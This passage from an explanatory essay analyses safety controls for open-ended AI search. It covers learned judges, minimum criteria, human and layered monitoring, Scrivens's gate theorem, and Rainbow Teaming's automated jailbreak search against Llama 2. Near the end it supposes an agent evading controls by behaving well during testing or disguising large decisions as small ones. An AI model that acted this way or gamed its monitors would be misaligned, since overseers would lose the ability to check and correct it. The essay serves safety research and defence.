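| All equally likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress only | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

OMNI's agent even learned more of the tasks in Crafter when the repetitive ones were included. The language model's choices worked almost as well as those of a judge that the researchers built to give the right answers. But these were easy judgements, because the researchers had made the boring tasks by changing a number, joining two tasks or rewording one. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew random tasks with up to ten stages, and many were far too hard, so part of OMNI's lead there must come from choosing feasible tasks rather than interesting ones.

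Zhang and colleagues expect any judge of this kind to develop faults once something optimises against it. A program trained to invent tasks that score well with the judge might eventually produce high-scoring tasks that people find pointless. They suggest having people correct the judge as often as necessary. Their hopes for the technology also depend on solving the "real, significant challenges of AI safety and existential risk", which OMNI does not attempt.

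Selecting for interestingness does not screen out dangerous results, since a new nerve poison would be very interesting. A developer could also ask the language model to judge harm, but that judgement would become less reliable too if a search optimised against it. In the kitchen experiment, GPT-4 both proposed the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them, so a mistaken idea of success could have affected both.

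### Minimum standards for every candidate

A minimal criterion is a condition that a candidate must meet to stay in the search, with no advantage for exceeding it. The maze experiments that preceded POET used one. Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety conditions into such searches, which fits Stanley's view of constraints.

Candidates earn no extra credit for exceeding the safety test's passing mark, which helps because nothing pushes them to extremes on the test. But a search that makes thousands of attempts may well find an unsafe candidate that passes, and that candidate survives just as well as a safe one.

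In simple cases, a designer can state the condition exactly, for example that a robot's arm must stay out of a marked area. For systems that work with language, Sheth and colleagues propose written principles that a language model would apply to new situations. They accept that such rules can't cover every kind of harm.

Applying a minimum standard after testing a dangerous candidate is too late if the test itself does the damage. Ecoffet and colleagues propose two benchmarks for avoiding such tests. In one, novelty search would have to find as many ways of driving as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. In the other, MAP-Elites would have to find good solutions for certain cells of its grid without ever finding one for certain forbidden cells. The search might avoid the forbidden cells by learning which kinds of candidate tend to lead to them.

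They also suggest training a controller to set the incentives of an open-ended search so that the search produces a specified result. Success would show that people can steer such a search in principle, but in practice they would still have to specify the result exactly, including everything the search should avoid.

### Limits on how far the search may go

Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. They also suggest limiting how much more novel or complex each artifact may be than the one before.

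A limit on how much each design may differ from the last slows the search but doesn't keep it near its starting point. If each design may differ from the last by one unit, the hundredth could be 100 units from the original. People would have more time to study the designs, which helps only if they do study them. A fixed boundary five units from a safe design would stop the search from drifting beyond it, but the search would probably run out of interesting designs inside the boundary and stop being open-ended.

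Both limits depend on how the designer measures distance. Deleting "not" from an instruction changes one word and reverses the meaning, so a limit on changes to text or code may allow a large change in behaviour. Measuring behaviour directly is better, but the designer must then know which differences in behaviour matter. Novelty search had the same problem in the mazes.

### People and other overseers

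People can also steer a search while it runs. Ecoffet and colleagues mention choosing which candidates reproduce, changing the incentives, stopping an agent before it causes harm, and breeding the results further by hand. In an earlier experiment, human choices made novelty search more efficient, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying whether such choices could also make the results safer.

The main obstacle is the time people need to judge results. Picbreeder's visitors could judge a picture at a glance, but a protein might take an expert ten minutes. If a search produced 10,000 proteins a day, judging them all would take more than 200 experts working eight hours each. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore suggest training a model on human preferences and letting it make most of the choices. This brings back the problem that a search can find results that score well with the model but aren't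 what people want.

Stanley's tentative proposal, that people approve only an AI's large decisions, would also reduce the work. It makes most sense when people can tell in advance that a decision is large, such as whether to build a power station or release a modified organism. But Stanley also thinks nobody can tell which discoveries will matter later, and this makes it hard to know which decisions are large. An agent might also do something drastic through a long series of small decisions, none of which needed approval.

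Sheth and colleagues describe layered monitoring, in which monitors that use little compute examine everything and pass suspicious cases to better ones. Suppose a search produces 10,000 artifacts, of which 100 are dangerous, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and 2 per cent of the rest. People would examine only 293 artifacts instead of 10,000, but they would miss five dangerous ones.

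A monitor may also work less well as the artifacts become less familiar. Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve along with the system, perhaps through their own open-ended search, and learn to assess new kinds of artifact as they appear. This is an untested research direction. The main difficulty is deciding what to reward the overseer for. Rewarding it for catching harmful artifacts requires a way to establish which ones are harmful. If people can no longer tell, the overseer and the system might change together and keep reporting good results while harm increases.

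### Gates for self-modification

A self-improving system could have a gate, a test that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Even a very good gate may not be good enough if the system keeps changing. Suppose there is an independent 0.1 per cent chance at each step that the gate accepts a dangerous change. The chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 steps is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

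After 5,000 steps it is over 99 per cent. Preventing this requires a gate that becomes stricter over time, but such a gate may also reject nearly every harmless change.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turns this trade-off into a theorem. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts the change proposed at step $n$ if it is dangerous, and $\text{TPR}_n$, the true positive rate, the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens wants

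$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\text{TPR}_n=\infty.$$

The first condition keeps the total of false acceptances finite over unlimited time, and the second keeps useful acceptances coming without limit.

Both conditions are weaker than they sound. A total risk of 3 would satisfy the first because it is finite, but if it consisted of many small independent risks, the chance of never accepting a dangerous change would be only about 5 per cent. The second condition counts safe changes even if they improve nothing.

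The theorem concerns gates that classify changes by their measurable features. It assumes that the changes are continuous adjustments to a system's parameters and that the mix of safe and dangerous changes stays the same over time. It also assumes that the two kinds overlap, so that a safe change never has features that no dangerous change could have. Scrivens then uses a standard inequality,

$$\text{TPR}_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\,\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

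where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on how much the two kinds overlap. If the designer makes $\delta_n$ fall like $1/n^2$ and $\beta$ is 3/4, then $\text{TPR}_n$ must fall at least as fast as $1/n^{1.5}$, and those numbers have a finite total. The same happens whenever $\delta_n$ falls like $1/n^p$ with $p$ greater than 1, provided the overlap meets a technical condition. The gate therefore can't meet both conditions.

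For example, suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and dangerous changes form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If the best possible gate lets through one in 1,000 dangerous changes, it accepts 1.8 per cent of the safe ones. If it lets through only one in a million dangerous changes, it accepts about 0.009 per cent of the safe ones, or about 87 in a million. Scrivens compares this with a gate that can prove half of the safe changes safe, which would accept 500,000 in a million.

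The impossibility result has exceptions. If $\delta_n$ falls only just fast enough for its sum to be finite, as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$ does, Scrivens concedes that the best classifier might meet both conditions, though it would still accept very few safe changes over any practical period. The theorem doesn't apply if the two kinds of change are perfectly separable, and it may not apply if the set of possible changes is discrete. An ordinary classifier may be adequate for a system that will make 100 changes or fewer. The theorem also assumes that the mix of changes stays the same, which fits open-ended search badly, although Scrivens has a version that drops this assumption but needs stricter conditions.

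The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that every classifier gate failed in 18 configurations. This is evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but the paper's claim that no classifier can meet both conditions leaves out the exceptions.

### A gate that uses proof

Scrivens describes a gate that escapes the theorem by accepting only changes it can prove safe. It starts from a system that people have already verified, with a safety margin $m$. If a change of one unit in the system's parameters can alter its behaviour by at most $L$, any change smaller than

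$$r=\frac{m}{L}$$

is safe. Suppose a robot clears every obstacle by 10 centimetres, and changing its settings by one unit moves its path by at most 2 centimetres. The gate can then accept any change that leaves the settings less than five units from the original.

This is also a yes-or-no rule about changes. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no change within five units is dangerous, so safe and dangerous changes don't overlap there. A trained classifier that accepted exactly the same changes would be just as safe, but nobody would know it. The rule's advantage is that it comes with a proof and checks distance, a feature that separates some safe changes from all the dangerous ones.

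The gate meets both of Scrivens's conditions but doesn't allow open-ended improvement. Once the robot's settings have moved three units, its guaranteed clearance shrinks to 4 centimetres, so the settings can move only two more units in that direction. The system can keep making small changes forever, but its settings can never be more than five units from where they started unless someone verifies a new starting point.

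Scrivens also tested the gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by altering 147,456 adjustable numbers. All 50 changes inside the permitted region passed the safety test, as did 92 of 100 outside it. But the test checked only that the model didn't become much worse at predicting text, and a model can predict text very well while giving dangerous advice. $L$ was also an estimate, so the guarantee holds only if the estimate was high enough. The formula gave a radius of about 97, which Scrivens cut to 2.53, so the test is weak evidence about whether the formula's own limit would have been safe.

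### Open-ended search as a safety test

Open-ended search can also make other systems safer by finding their faults. Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan helped develop, uses MAP-Elites to find prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a grid with ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

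In each round the program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to target, favouring cells where the attacks are still weak. One language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell, and the model under test answers it. Another language model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps whichever prompt led to the less safe answer. Because prompts are rewritten for other cells, one prompt can serve as a stepping stone to a quite different kind of attack. Samvelyan found that the method worked less well when it wrote new prompts from scratch or rewrote prompts only for the cell they were already in.

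After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the prompts worked against a small version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Samvelyan then retrained the model to refuse 1,200 prompts from 12 grids and tested it on 300 prompts from three others.

| Test | Attacks that worked before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the three other grids | 92% | 0.3% |
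| A new search against the model | 92% | 39% |

The model was hardly worse at other things after retraining, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 22.4 to 21.9 per cent. Retraining also stopped a different automated attack, which had worked 14 per cent of the time.

The second row better shows how safe the model had become. The 300 test prompts came from searches against the old model, so passing them showed mainly that the model had learned to resist similar attacks. A new search could look for its remaining weaknesses, which makes this a simple working example of a test that changes along with the system. A drop from 92 to 39 per cent is still a big improvement, and Samvelyan expects that more rounds of searching and retraining will reduce the figure further.

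The method depends on automatic judges, which make mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with people 81 per cent of the time about whether an answer was unsafe, about as often as people agreed with each other. In a separate test on cybersecurity, an automatic judge counted every attack as successful, while human experts put the figure between 80 and 94 per cent. People also choose the categories in advance, so the search won't target any kind of harm they leave out.

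Meta has used Rainbow Teaming to test and improve Llama 3. A related method from the same thesis searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. It found situations where TiZero scored own goals or misjudged the offside rule, and where weaker programs did better.

Samvelyan's results also support Sheth and colleagues' reply that gains in robustness don't remove the need for safety analysis. Each search attacked a fixed model, and retraining that model just once made the old prompts a misleading test.

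### Processes, agents and capable overseers

An open-ended process is easier to steer than an open-ended agent because a process has points at which people can intervene. For example, an engineer can change the program that runs the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, and that program has no goal of preventing such changes. To steer an agent, people have to influence its training or limit what it can do.

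| Method | For an open-ended process | For an open-ended agent | Must the overseer be at least as capable as the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned judge of interestingness | Can choose tasks or candidates | Can guide training, but not what the agent does afterwards | Yes, once artifacts are hard to understand |
| Minimum standards | Can remove candidates | Can block certain actions | Not where a simple test is enough |
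| Novelty and complexity limits | Can slow or confine the search | Can limit each update to the agent | Not to measure a change, but perhaps to know what it means |
| Human approval | Can control which results leave the search | Works if the agent can't act without permission | Yes, if the danger is hard to see |
| Co-evolving overseers | Could examine each result | Could watch the agent's actions | Yes, unless harm is easier to recognise than to cause |
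| Gates that use proof | Can accept or reject changes | Can do the same for changes to the agent | No |
| Rainbow Teaming | Can test the models it produces | Can test a fixed version of the agent | No, if bad behaviour is easy to recognise |

An agent that cares about its future discoveries has a reason to evade these controls if they stop it from exploring. It might behave well during testing, or describe a large decision as a small one. The same problem can arise if a process produces agents with their own reasons to deceive the people in charge of it.

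An overseer doesn't always have to be as capable as the system, since checking something can be much easier than producing it. The proof checker Lean can check a mathematical proof that neither it nor its users could have found. But Lean needs an exact statement of what the proof is supposed to show, and a safety gate that relies on proof needs an equally exact statement of what counts as safe. For a robot arm, that might be a minimum distance from the nearest person. Nobody has written such a statement for an AI that invents new chemicals, business plans and computer programs.
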